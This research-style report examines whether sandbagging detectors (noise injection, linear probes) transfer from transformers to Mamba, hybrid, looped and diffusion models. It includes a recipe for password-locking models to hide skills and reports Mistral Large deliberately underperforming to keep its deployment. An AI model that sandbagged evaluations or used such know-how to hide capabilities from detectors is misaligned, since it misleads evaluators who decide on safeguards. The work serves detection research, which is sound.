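# Portability of sandbagging detection from transformers to other AI architectures

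## Sandbagging, the techniques for detecting it, and the architectures in question

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by an AI system on a test of what it can do. AI companies and governments run capability evaluations, which test skills such as finding software flaws or planning laboratory work, to judge how risky a model is and which safeguards it needs before release. A model that scores below its real ability looks safer than it is. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) counts deliberate underperformance as sandbagging whether the developer arranged it or the system initiated it, and excludes accidental underperformance. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) also excludes ordinary failure and refusals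 on safety grounds.

A developer might want a model to score low to escape regulation. The evidence for sandbagging that starts with the model itself comes from contrived settings. For example, Tice and colleagues instructed Mistral Large to do its best, but it did worse on grade-school maths when they planted a developer note warning that too good a result would stop its deployment.

A low score is good evidence of inability only if a capable model would rarely produce one. If an incapable model nearly always fails a test and an honest, capable model fails it by bad luck 2% of the time, a failure favours inability by about 50 to 1. If there is also a 20% chance that a capable model holds back, capable models fail about 22% of the time, and the same failure favours inability by less than 5 to 1. Asking more questions does not help much, because a model that holds back on one question will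 probably hold back on the next.

Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to fail maths word problems when the prompt included a tag announcing an external audit. Qwen 2.5-7B got 72% of 50 problems right without the tag and 2% with it. Its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions and plain arithmetic changed by at most two percentage points. An auditor who saw only the tagged run would have concluded that the model knew its facts but could not solve maths word problems.

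### Two detectors and one test bed

Elicitation is any method for bringing out a model's full performance, such as better prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Detection aims to establish whether the model was holding back at all, so a detector has to avoid false alarms as well as misses. The UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game in which one team hid sandbaggers among harmless models and another team looked for them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagger. The training also raised the scores of some harmless models, so it was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

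To detect sandbagging with noise injection, the evaluator adds Gaussian noise to the model's weights and reruns the test. If the model was already doing its best, its score should fall or stay the same. If it was sandbagging, the noise may disrupt the behavior of holding back while leaving much of the model's skill intact, in which case the score rises.

A linear probe is a detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. It computes a weighted sum of these numbers and compares the sum with a threshold. The evaluator trains the weights on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and then applies the probe to the suspect run.

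To test either detector, researchers need a model that they know is underperforming. They can use a password-locked model, which is trained to do badly unless a trigger string appears in the prompt. Adding the string reveals the model's underlying ability. Password-locked models are one kind of model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault. When a probe detects sandbagging in a password-locked model, the result depends on both the probe and the way the model was locked.

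### Inside a transformer layer

Linear probes are older than the transformer: Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio were already using them on image classifiers in 2016. Researchers developed password-locked models and the noise test for sandbagging on transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, and most work on probing for deception has used transformers too. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, often several thousand numbers long. Every layer reads that vector, computes an update and adds the update back. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, with r for the residual stream:

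r′ = r + Attention(r)

r_next = r′ + MLP(r′)

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. For every token, attention computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query with the keys of the current and earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Keys and values from earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the software stores them in a cache, which gains one entry per token in each attention layer.

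That cache can carry a password's whole effect. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) saved the keys and values that the password had left in the caches of three password-locked transformers. Inserting them into runs whose prompts contained no password restored the models' full ability. A model without such a cache has to store the password's effect somewhere else.

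### State-space and linear-attention models

A state-space model replaces attention with a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that each layer carries from one token to the next. Mamba is the best-known design. At token t, a Mamba layer with input x_t updates its state h_t and produces an output y_t:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t what the new token writes to the state, and C_t what the layer reads out. D passes the input straight through. The decay has the form A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is negative and the step size Δ_t is positive, so each entry of A_t lies between 0 and 1. If A = −1 and Δ_t = 0.01, the layer keeps 99% of its state at each token, and about 37% of an old entry remains after 100 tokens. If Δ_t = 1, about 37% remains after one token. Mamba computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from the current input, so the layer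 can retain some tokens and let others fade. A short convolution over the last few tokens also moves information between positions.

Linear attention starts from transformer attention and arrives at nearly the same mechanism. It drops the step that makes the attention weights sum to one, so the output at token t is the sum of v_i (k_i · q_t) over the tokens so far, where v, k and q are values, keys and queries. The layer can then store only a running total of the products of values and keys, which is a matrix of fixed size, and apply each query to it. *XLSR-MamBo* (2026) presents Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, as linear attention whose running total shrinks by some factor at every token. A further variant, the gated delta rule, also erases whatever in the running total conflicts with the new entry.

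A fixed-size memory loses information. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves that no state-space model can copy its input reliably unless its state grows in proportion to the input's length, whereas a small transformer can copy very long inputs. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) reports that the loss can also be sudden: certain short strings make Mamba's state shrink within a few tokens, and what it held before cannot be recovered.

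Mamba and RWKV, a recurrent design based on linear attention, still have a residual stream. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) note in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that both add each layer's output to a running vector, as transformers do. Open-weight models without attention include the 2025 RWKV-7 series and two 2024 models cited in *Mambalaya* (2026), Falcon Mamba 7B and Codestral Mamba.

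### Hybrid, looped and diffusion models

A hybrid model mixes attention layers with state-space or linear-attention layers. Most of its layers therefore need little compute on long texts, and the few attention layers let it recall earlier text exactly. Jamba and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 family are hybrids, and NVIDIA added two more in October 2026 with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 are also hybrids, with three gated-delta layers for each full-attention layer. Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 are mostly ordinary transformers, so a hybrid has to be identified by the layer types listed in its configuration file rather than by its brand name.

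No one seems to have published a count of what share of open-weight models are hybrids. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication. It tested probes on three open-weight families, up to the largest sizes, and at least two of the three, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron-3, are hybrids. The study was not designed to sample architectures. Someone who downloads a strong open model in late 2026 may well get a hybrid without meaning to.

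A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Li (2026), in *Quantizing Looped Transformers*, describes each loop as computing the next latent state from the current one and a fixed encoding of the prompt. Huginn-3.5B reaches an effective depth of 132 layers at 32 loops, and Ouro-1.4B runs its 24 layers four times. The layers inside the block have residual connections, but in Huginn and Recurrent-Llama-1.4B, everything carried over from the previous loop first passes through an adapter, a single linear map with no residual path around it.

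Diffusion language models generate text through repeated denoising steps rather than from left to right. The answer begins as a row of masked positions. At each step the model predicts all the masked positions at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again, until no masks remain. LLaDA and Dream, both from 2025, are open-weight examples, and both use a transformer with bidirectional attention. Because later positions influence earlier ones, the ordinary key-value cache no longer applies, though some newer variants generate text in blocks and cache the finished ones. Barez and colleagues point out that diffusion models complicate interpretability work, because many studies use the predicted next token as the sign of what a model is doing, and a diffusion model fills several positions at once.

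| Architecture | Where information about earlier text sits | Weights reused within one answer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Key-value cache, one entry per token in each layer | All layers, once per token; old cache entries stay as they were | Yes |
| State-space or linear attention | Fixed-size recurrent state in each layer; in Mamba also a short convolution | All layers, once per token; each pass rewrites the same state | Yes, in Mamba and RWKV |
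| Hybrid | Cache in the attention layers, recurrent state in the others | All layers, once per token; only the recurrent layers rewrite a state | Yes |
| Looped | Key-value cache, plus a latent state that passes from loop to loop | The shared block, several times per token | Yes inside the block; some models have an entry adapter without one |
| Diffusion | The text itself, which the model rereads at each step | The whole network, once per denoising step | Yes with a transformer inside; computed afresh at each step |

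### What each technique takes for granted

Noise injection works only if random damage disrupts the underperformance before it disrupts the skill. Tice and colleagues claim only that noise will sometimes do this. They call the resulting signal model-agnostic and speak of various architectures, but the eight models they tested (from the Mistral, Phi-3, Llama and DeepSeek families) are all transformers. The method may not carry over to recurrent layers, where a small error can compound with each token. If noise changes a layer's decay factor from 0.99 to 0.98, the share of an old entry that survives 100 tokens drops from 37% to 13%. Nobody has shown whether such errors would disrupt the underperformance or the skill first.

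An evaluator who uses a linear probe assumes that the relevant fact appears as a direction in the activations, and that they know where to look for it. The general idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that projecting the activations onto a fixed direction measures how strongly a concept is present. Barez and colleagues list it among the field's working hypotheses and say that none of these has a rigorous proof.

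The evidence on sandbagging in transformers is fairly good. Tan and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that separates honest runs from sandbagging ones. Resetting the coordinate along that direction at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model uses the direction. Even in transformers, however, the same repair failed at every layer against a lock whose training had scrambled a whole band of layers. In a state-space model, it is also unclear where to look, because the trace of a password could sit in the recurrent state and reach the residual stream only when a layer reads it out.

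Using trained locks as a test bed also assumes that they resemble real sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn in *Did you lie?* that fine-tuning may teach a model to give a false answer by reflex, with no internal sense that the answer is false, in which case a deception probe would have nothing to detect. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The same problem applies to locks trained into Mamba by the same method.

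There is almost no direct evidence outside transformers. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tried noise injection on a sandbagging model with any other architecture. Probes have been tried on hybrid models trained to sandbag. Cooney and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to do badly on maths questions in English and normally in other languages, and Hollinsworth and colleagues later probed the Qwen 3.6 version. Both teams tested their probes by asking the model about its behaviour and scoring its denials. It is still unknown whether a probe would fire while the model was getting the maths wrong.

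The denials were hard to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 63% on this model. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50%. The figure appears to come from their most elaborate probe, a small transformer, not a linear one.

The closest experiment on a pure state-space model is older and concerns false answers in general. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained only on easy questions with truthful answers still identified the right answers to hard "Bob" questions, with AUROCs above 70%. No test of either detector on a sandbagging looped or diffusion model has been found.

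## Building a non-transformer test model with a known hidden capability

If an evaluator adds noise to a Mamba model and its test score does not rise, either the model was already performing at its full ability or noise injection does not work on Mamba. Suppose the evaluator initially put the probability of sandbagging at 20%. Assuming no false alarms, the flat score lowers that probability to about 5% if the method catches 80% of sandbagging Mamba models, but leaves it at 20% if the method catches none. Evaluators can't tell which figure applies until the method has been tested on a Mamba model known to be sandbagging, so they need to build such a model first.

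The evaluator also needs a benign control, a model with the same kind of training but no hidden underperformance. Without one, a detector that flags any fine-tuned model would appear to detect sandbagging.

### The password-locking recipe

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard recipe for building a model with a hidden capability, which is to train it to imitate a strong model when a password is present and a weak model otherwise. The paper considers a model to possess a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, even if the model does not exhibit it under ordinary prompts.

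1. Take a capable base model and fine-tune a copy of it on the task, to serve as the source of good answers. For programming problems, the base was DeepSeek Coder 7B and the copy learned from GPT-4's solutions.
2. Take a much weaker model, such as Pythia-1B, and fine-tune it to imitate the good answers. It will do so badly. Without this training it often makes no real attempt at the problem.
3. Collect one answer from each source for every training problem x. Pair the weak answer with x alone, and the strong answer with p + x + p, where p is the password.
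4. Add decoys to the weak examples. Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password in 80% of them, such as a remark about swordfish or a chess opening, and left the other 20% bare. Decoys keep the model from learning to do well whenever the prompt contains something odd.
5. Train the original base model on the mixture, scoring it only on the answers. They made eight passes over the problems and drew fresh answers for each pass.
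6. Test the result on new problems, with and without the password.

The weak answers need to be believably bad. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried locking a model to uniformly random tokens, but the lock worked poorly because they tested models by always taking the most likely next token. When all tokens are about equally likely, a slight remaining preference for the right one is enough to select it.

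Training a model on mistakes that a capable model was told to make has a different drawback, which is that the mistakes can reveal the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues built a sandbagger this way for a practice round of the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. Its code stopped loops one step early and rounded to one decimal place when the task required two, and the team looking for sandbaggers caught it by reading that code. For the main game, Taylor and colleagues switched to imitating a weaker model, whose mistakes are genuine.

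### Cedar, Oak and the check that the skill survives

The main game had five models, two of them sandbaggers fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B. One of these, Cedar, underperforms broadly by imitating Llama 3.1 8B unless its password is present. It learned to match the smaller model's full probability distribution over the next token, which provides more information than sampled answers. That method works on any text, so 80% of the training data was educational web pages, and none of it came from the game's tests. Cedar's password is three reserved tokens that Llama's original training never used, placed at the start of the input.

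Oak underperforms only on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string. The usual four-space indentation in the tool descriptions triggers the underperformance, and Oak does better when the indentation is two spaces.

| Model and test | Without password | With password | Before locking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Cedar, capture the flag | 31% | 58% | 56% |
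| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (science) | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Oak, capture the flag | 28% | 41% | 56% |

The other three models were benign, though two had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. Baobab overuses double negatives and Maple sometimes switches language while reasoning. Yew is Llama 3.1 8B with 300 extra layers that do nothing, so it looks like a 73-billion-parameter model that performs suspiciously badly. A benign model could score at most five points below its original on any test in the game, because nobody can reliably distinguish a model that has lost a skill from one that is hiding it.

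A sandbagger had to meet a stricter rule, which required the password to raise the score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more, with p below 0.05 on McNemar's test at 100 samples. The password also could not contain any help with the task. McNemar's test uses only the questions whose outcome changes. If 15 of 100 answers go from wrong to right and 5 go the other way, the gain is 10 points and p is about 0.04, which passes. If the counts are 20 and 10, the gain is the same but p is about 0.10, which fails.

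Oak passes the 10-point threshold, but even with its password it scores 15 points below the original model (last column of the table), so the training apparently destroyed some skill as well as hiding some. A detector that leaves the weights otherwise intact should not be expected to recover the lost skill. Anyone who locks a model with a new architecture should report all three scores.

### The nearest existing models

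A hybrid test model could start from the Qwen models that Cooney and colleagues trained to do badly on English maths questions. For a model without attention, the closest starting point is the "Bob" models of Paulo and colleagues, who were repeating an earlier transformer experiment. They trained eleven versions, each on a different two-choice task, with systematically false labels for "Bob" prompts and correct labels for "Alice" prompts. They did the same with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data, so any difference is easier to attribute to the architecture.

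These models show that a trigger word can switch Mamba's behaviour, and they have already been used to test probes. They are less suitable for testing noise injection. On the questions where the "Bob" and "Alice" labels differ, a perfectly trained "Bob" model scores 0%, while random guessing would score 50%. Noise that merely scrambled the output would therefore raise the score without recovering any skill. Scrambling would not raise the score of a model that imitates a weaker one and scores at or above chance.

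The two designs may also differ internally. A model that is wrong every time may have to work out the right answer first, whereas a model that imitates a weaker one might never compute it. A probe that works on the "Bob" models could therefore fail on a Mamba version of Cedar. An evaluator could build that version by keeping the data format of Paulo and colleagues and replacing the false labels with answers from a smaller Mamba.

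### Choosing the weak model

The weak model should ideally share the strong one's architecture. Matching the weak model's probabilities, as was done with Cedar, requires a common vocabulary, which models of one family usually have. The weak model's errors should also be easier to imitate if the architecture is the same. A small transformer can copy long passages that a state-space model cannot hold in its state, so the "weak" transformer might outperform a strong state-space model on a test of recall.

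In a small model family, the weaker and stronger models may also perform too similarly. Yoshimura, Hayashi and Maeda (2024), in *MambaPEFT*, fine-tuned Mamba models of several sizes on eight commonsense tests. The 130-million-parameter model averaged 43.8% and the 1.4-billion-parameter model 53.0%. Even a lock that made the larger model perform exactly like the smaller one would create an average gap of only 9 points, just short of the auditing game's threshold. The gap varies widely by task. It was 22 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and under 3 on OpenBookQA, a science test. An evaluator should measure both models before training anything and pick a task where their scores are far apart.

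### Which weights the adapter touches

Cedar and Oak were not retrained in full. Their makers used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small correction, so that W′ = W + UV, where U and V are thin matrices. In a transformer, the adapter usually goes on the attention and MLP matrices. A Mamba layer has different parts:

- The input projection produces two streams, one that enters the recurrence and one that gates its output.
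- A matrix called x_proj computes B, C and a compressed form of the step size Δ, which a second matrix, dt_proj, expands.
- The layer stores A directly, and an output projection returns the result to the residual stream.

Galim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models*, trained these parts separately in Mamba 130M and averaged the scores over seven language-understanding tasks.

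| Part trained | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Input projection | LoRA | 81.2 |
| Output projection | LoRA | 80.5 |
| x_proj | LoRA | 76.9 |
| dt_proj | LoRA | 73.0 |
| A | All entries | 78.4 |
| Short convolution | All entries | 77.9 |
| Whole model | All weights | 80.5 |

The input and output projections perform best. They also performed best when Yoshimura and colleagues adapted a vision version of Mamba to image tasks, though the other parts ranked differently there. A proof by Galim and colleagues partly explains the input projection's advantage. In a simplified layer, changing the input projection can reproduce any change to dt_proj and to the weights behind B and C, though it cannot change A.

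This limit could matter more for a lock than for ordinary fine-tuning, because a lock only works if the model retains the fact that the password appeared across the whole question. An adapter on the input projection can still lengthen the layer's memory by lowering Δ, since the decay depends on Δ times A. But each channel has a single Δ, so lowering it slows the decay of all that channel's state entries together and also reduces how much each new token adds to them. If a lock works on short prompts and fails on long ones, training A directly is a sensible next step.

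*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) explains that Mamba's fast code stores the recurrence's weights for B, C and Δ in one block of memory, which makes it hard to attach an adapter to any one of them. The paper also proves that a single adapter on the block ties the three updates together. An evaluator who wants a lock that acts only through Δ, for example, would need slower code that keeps the matrices separate.

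Another option, suggested by Yoshimura and colleagues, is to add new entries to the state and train only those, leaving the original memory untouched. That would suit a lock, but the evidence on how well the method works is mixed. With 170,000 training examples, it matched or beat LoRA on Yoshimura and colleagues' largest Mamba, but Galim and colleagues found it among the worst methods on most of their tasks. Starting with the input and output projections is safer. A second lock placed elsewhere would then show whether a detector depends on where the hidden behaviour is.

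### Where the password stands

In a transformer, the keys and values of an early password remain in the cache for as long as the text does. A state-space layer has to keep the password in its state, where it fades. If Δ is constant, the share of an entry that survives n tokens is

exp(−n Δ|A|).

With Δ|A| = 0.01, 37% of the password's trace remains after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500. A few worked examples before the question can easily take up 500 tokens. With Δ|A| = 0.001, 61% remains after 500 tokens. A single channel can contain both entries that fade quickly and entries that fade slowly. Mamba initializes |A| to 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the sixteenth entry starts out fading sixteen times as fast as the first.

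A trained Mamba computes Δ separately for each token, so it can learn to ignore irrelevant text and won't necessarily forget the password. If it does forget, the locked model does badly even with the password, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the training destroyed the skill. To tell the two apart, the evaluator can insert 0, 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens of neutral text between the password and the question. If the password improves performance less as the inserted text gets longer, that suggests forgetting.

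Greenblatt and colleagues put the password at both ends of the prompt, which leaves one copy close to the answer. Taylor and colleagues wanted it only at the start. They reasoned that a model that has not yet seen the password would process the text before it in a mixture of its strong and weak modes, and that interpretability tools might detect this. In a recurrent model, putting the password only at the start conflicts with the need to keep it close to the answer. Training on prompts with varied gaps between the two might resolve this by teaching the model to retain an early password. Retention also needs to be checked on long answers, because after 500 tokens of reasoning, even a password at the end of the prompt is 500 tokens back.

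### Hybrid, looped and diffusion models

In a password-locked hybrid, the attention layers can carry the password while the recurrent layers do nothing unusual, so a detector that succeeds may have succeeded only on the transformer part. Galim and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared fine-tuning methods on Jamba, so they froze the attention layers and trained only the Mamba layers. Locking a model this way puts the learned change in the recurrent layers, although the frozen attention layers can still pass the password along.

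The points below about looped and diffusion models are inferred from how they work. The training data for a looped model can stay the same, but an adapter on the shared block acts on every loop. A lock trained at four loops might not work at eight, so the evaluator should fix the number of loops or check the lock at each number they plan to use. The same model stopped after fewer loops could also serve as the weak model, if it is clearly worse at the task.

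A diffusion model processes the whole prompt at every denoising step, so a password early in the prompt remains available throughout. However, the evaluator has to change the training by masking parts of the weak or strong answer and training the model to fill them in, with the prompt left visible. Because the number of denoising steps can affect the score, the evaluator should use the same number with and without the password.

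### What a lock does inside the model

An evaluator who knows how sandbagging works in transformers can check whether it works the same way in another architecture. Tan and colleagues proposed a causal model of sandbagging in transformers and tested it on Qwen 2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using multiple-choice science questions. In their account, early layers encode the intent to sandbag along one direction of the residual stream, called the sandbagging axis, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer.

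To find the axis v at a given layer, they average the residual stream at the last prompt token over 40 questions, once in the honest condition and once in the locked condition, and take the difference, scaled to length one. They then replace the locked run's coordinate along v with the honest average t:

h′ = h + (t − h · v) v

Everything else in the residual stream h stays the same. They score the edit by the share of the lost accuracy it restores:

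R = (edited − locked) / (honest − locked)

The theory predicts that one edit should be enough only if it comes after the last layer that writes the intent and before the first layer where the model commits to a wrong answer. If the edit comes too early, later layers write the intent again. If it comes too late, the model has already committed to the wrong answer. The median recovery was 96% for locks made by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The edit fails on locks with a scrambled band of layers because each layer in the band writes the intent and disturbs the answer in the same step.

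Mamba has a residual stream, so an evaluator could run this edit on it without changes. The second method of Tan and colleagues, which replays the keys and values that the password leaves in the cache, has no direct equivalent in a model without attention. The recurrent state seems to be the natural substitute, though they did not test it. The evaluator would run the model on the text through the password, save every layer's state and the last few inputs to its short convolution, and then run the question without the password, starting from those saved values.

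This should restore the skill if the lock works with an ordinary password. Galim and colleagues show that text inserted before the input can affect a state-space layer only through the layer's state when the input begins. Restoring only some layers' states would be more informative, because it could show which ones carry the password. In a hybrid, the evaluator could restore the cache and the recurrent states separately.

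A transformer can add extra keys and values to those it already has, but loading a saved state into a recurrent layer erases what the layer has already read. Adding the difference between two states would avoid this. Paulo and colleagues did something similar with RWKV-5. They took the difference between the states left by "Use French" and "Write in English", added half of it just before the answer, and got a story in French. An addition made earlier in the prompt would fade, as the password itself does. Any such test also needs a control state from an ordinary sentence, because Tan and colleagues found that recovery in transformers depended surprisingly little on the password's exact content.

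### Whether locked models resemble real sandbagging

A model built this way may still be the wrong test case. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model can follow a simple built-in rule, whereas a model with its own reasons for holding back might take its whole situation into account. Their training also makes the hidden capability unusually prominent, which may make it easier to elicit. Taylor and colleagues, like Cooney and colleagues, worry that training may produce only a reflex, with no internal sense of underperforming. They place their own models somewhere between harmless underperformance and coherent scheming. The sandbagger from their practice round, which was trained on deliberate mistakes, was easier to detect, and they take this as weak evidence that a model with a clearer sense of what it is doing would be too.

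Both teams have a partial reply. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers that were locked from the start, to check that their findings did not depend on adding the lock late. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many examples. Taylor and colleagues defend direct training as a stand-in for a developer who sets out to fool evaluators, and for future systems that can decide to sandbag without writing out their reasoning. They concede that this is probably too cautious for today's models. They also argue that a real sandbagger might, like their trained models, have no sense of underperforming.

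## Noise injection: the procedure and its record on transformers

Noise injection requires a copy of the model's weights and a test with right and wrong answers. The evaluator does not need to know what any weight does, guess a password, or write correct demonstrations. Tice and colleagues expected that noise would, at least some of the time, disrupt deliberate underperformance before it damaged skill, and that it would almost never help an honest model much. Later work has cast doubt on both expectations.

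### The sweep

1. Run the test on the unmodified model and record its score, b.
2. Choose a noise level σ. For every weight, draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add it to the weight.
3. Rerun the test with the same questions, prompts and settings.
4. Repeat for every σ from 0.0001 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with fresh noise each time. This makes 100 noisy models.
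5. Repeat the whole sweep with five random seeds, for 500 noisy models in all.
6. Take the best score among them, m, and compute the improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

If a model scores 40% without noise and its best noisy version scores 60%, the ratio is 1.5. A model that isn't sandbagging should have a ratio close to 1.

Tice and colleagues tested noise levels only up to 0.01, because their models became incoherent above that, and they found the step size by trial and error. The most effective noise level varied a lot between models. In a follow-up with more seeds, they used 0.0052 for a locked DeepSeek model, 0.0012 for Llama 3 8B and 0.0004 for Mistral 7B. A sweep in steps of 0.001 would have missed the Mistral value.

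The method takes a lot of computing. Applying it to one model on one multiple-choice test took about 500 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, and tests with written-out maths took about five times as long.

### Results on eight transformers

Tice and colleagues tested three kinds of sandbagging, all on transformers. In most runs, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to do badly. Two models, DeepSeek Math 7B and a version of Mistral 7B, had password locks. Mistral Large underperformed without being instructed to, because of the developer note about deployment. The table gives a selection of their ratios. ARC is a school science test (they call it AI2), WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and GSM8K is grade-school maths.

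| Model | Test | Cause of underperformance | Honest ratio | Sandbagging ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | ARC | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Phi-3-medium | WMDP | Prompt | 1.05 | 2.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | WMDP | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | Prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ARC | Prompt | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| Mistral 7B | WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
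| Mistral Large | GSM8K (30 problems) | Developer note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all the experiments, the highest average ratio for an honest model was 1.14 and the lowest for a sandbagging model was 1.18, so the two groups do not overlap. A small decision-tree classifier using only this ratio was tested on each model after training on the others. It was right 96.2% of the time with five seeds and about 85% with one.

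The Mistral Large result is the closest to model-initiated sandbagging. The model solved 66.6% of the 30 problems without noise, and two noisy versions solved all of them. In its wrong answers, the unmodified model wrote about staying below the score threshold in the developer note, while the two noisy versions never mentioned the note's incentives. The setting was fragile, however, because the model returned to full performance without noise when the researchers deleted a phrase saying that someone was monitoring the answers.

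### Reading a large ratio

The ratio cannot exceed 1/b, so a very large ratio requires a very low starting score. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.3 on ARC means it got fewer than 10% of the questions right before noise. Guessing on four-option questions would get 25%, so noise that only made the model guess would have produced a ratio above 2.5 without recovering any knowledge.

The Phi-3 models started low because Tice and colleagues told them to get the vast majority of questions wrong. They told Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to get about three quarters wrong. A model that follows this second instruction scores about as well as guessing, so random answers would not raise its ratio.

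A low starting score also makes the ratio unstable. If a locked model gets 2 questions in 100 right, every additional right answer adds 0.5 to the ratio. DeepSeek's ratio of 5.0 is an average over five repeats with a standard error of 1.67, so individual repeats typically differed from the average by almost 4. An evaluator should report the raw scores and the score expected from guessing next to any ratio.

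### Low-rank noise

Changing every weight for each run is slow and does not suit fast inference software. For the locked models and Mistral Large, Tice and colleagues put the noise in a LoRA adapter instead. In each linear layer, the adapter had a matrix U with r = 8 columns and a matrix V with r rows, and they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_LoRA to both.

Suppose the adapter starts at zero. Each entry of UV is then a sum of r products of two independent noise values. Each product has variance σ_LoRA⁴, so the entry has variance r σ_LoRA⁴. Direct noise has variance σ_direct². Setting these equal gives

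r σ_LoRA⁴ = σ_direct², so σ_LoRA = r^(−1/4) √σ_direct

Tice and colleagues use a different formula, because they postulate an extra factor of r²:

r σ_LoRA⁴ = r² σ_direct², so σ_LoRA = r^(1/4) √σ_direct

On its own, this formula makes the entries of UV r times as large as direct noise, or eight times at rank 8. The two match exactly only if the software also divides the adapter's output by r. LoRA libraries commonly multiply that output by α/r, where the user sets α, so the match holds when α = 1. Tice and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on Llama 3 8B and found largely overlapping results, which suggests that their settings were consistent. An evaluator who copies the formula with another α could test the wrong range of noise levels. Without the division by r, a nominal noise level of 0.002 at rank 8 would be 0.016, well past the point where the models became incoherent.

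Even when the entries match, the two kinds of noise differ as matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. For an n × n matrix of independent noise, the largest is about

2σ√n = 128σ when n = 4096

The low-rank noise packs the same total into r directions. U and V each stretch by about σ_LoRA √n, so if the entries match, the largest singular value of their product is about

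nσ/√r = 1,450σ when n = 4096 and r = 8

That is 11 times as large. Both kinds of noise disturb the layer's output by the same amount on average, but the effect of low-rank noise varies much more between inputs. If the inputs point in random directions, the squared size of the disturbance varies by about 2% under full noise and about 50% under rank-8 noise. Rank-8 noise also confines the disturbance to eight directions of the output. One draw might therefore miss a lock that the next draw strongly disrupts, which would be a reason to use more seeds.

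### The best of 500 runs

Taking the best of 500 scores inflates the ratio even when noise does nothing useful. If a model answers each of 30 questions correctly with probability two thirds, and runs are independent, an average run gets 20 right. The best of 500 gets about 27 right, so the expected ratio is about 1.36 even without sandbagging. Longer tests reduce the expected ratio to about 1.2 with 100 questions and 1.07 with 1,000.

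Real runs are not independent, because the noisy models all answer the same questions, many of which are hard for all of them, and very small noise leaves most answers unchanged. Scores therefore vary less than in this calculation, and the true inflation is smaller.

The honest version of Mistral Large had a ratio of only 1.075, but it started near the ceiling. A model would get this ratio if it solved 28 of the 30 problems without noise (rounded to 93%) and all 30 in its best noisy run, and no higher ratio is possible from that starting score. The low ratio therefore doesn't show that the inflation is negligible, and it can't be used to estimate how much an honest model that solves 67% of the problems would gain from 500 tries.

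The perfect scores are stronger evidence than the ratio of 1.515. The independent-draw calculation gives about a 0.3% chance that any of 500 runs solves all 30 problems, but Mistral Large did it twice. Chance selection could explain a ratio of 1.3 on the same problems, but it is a poor explanation for two perfect scores.

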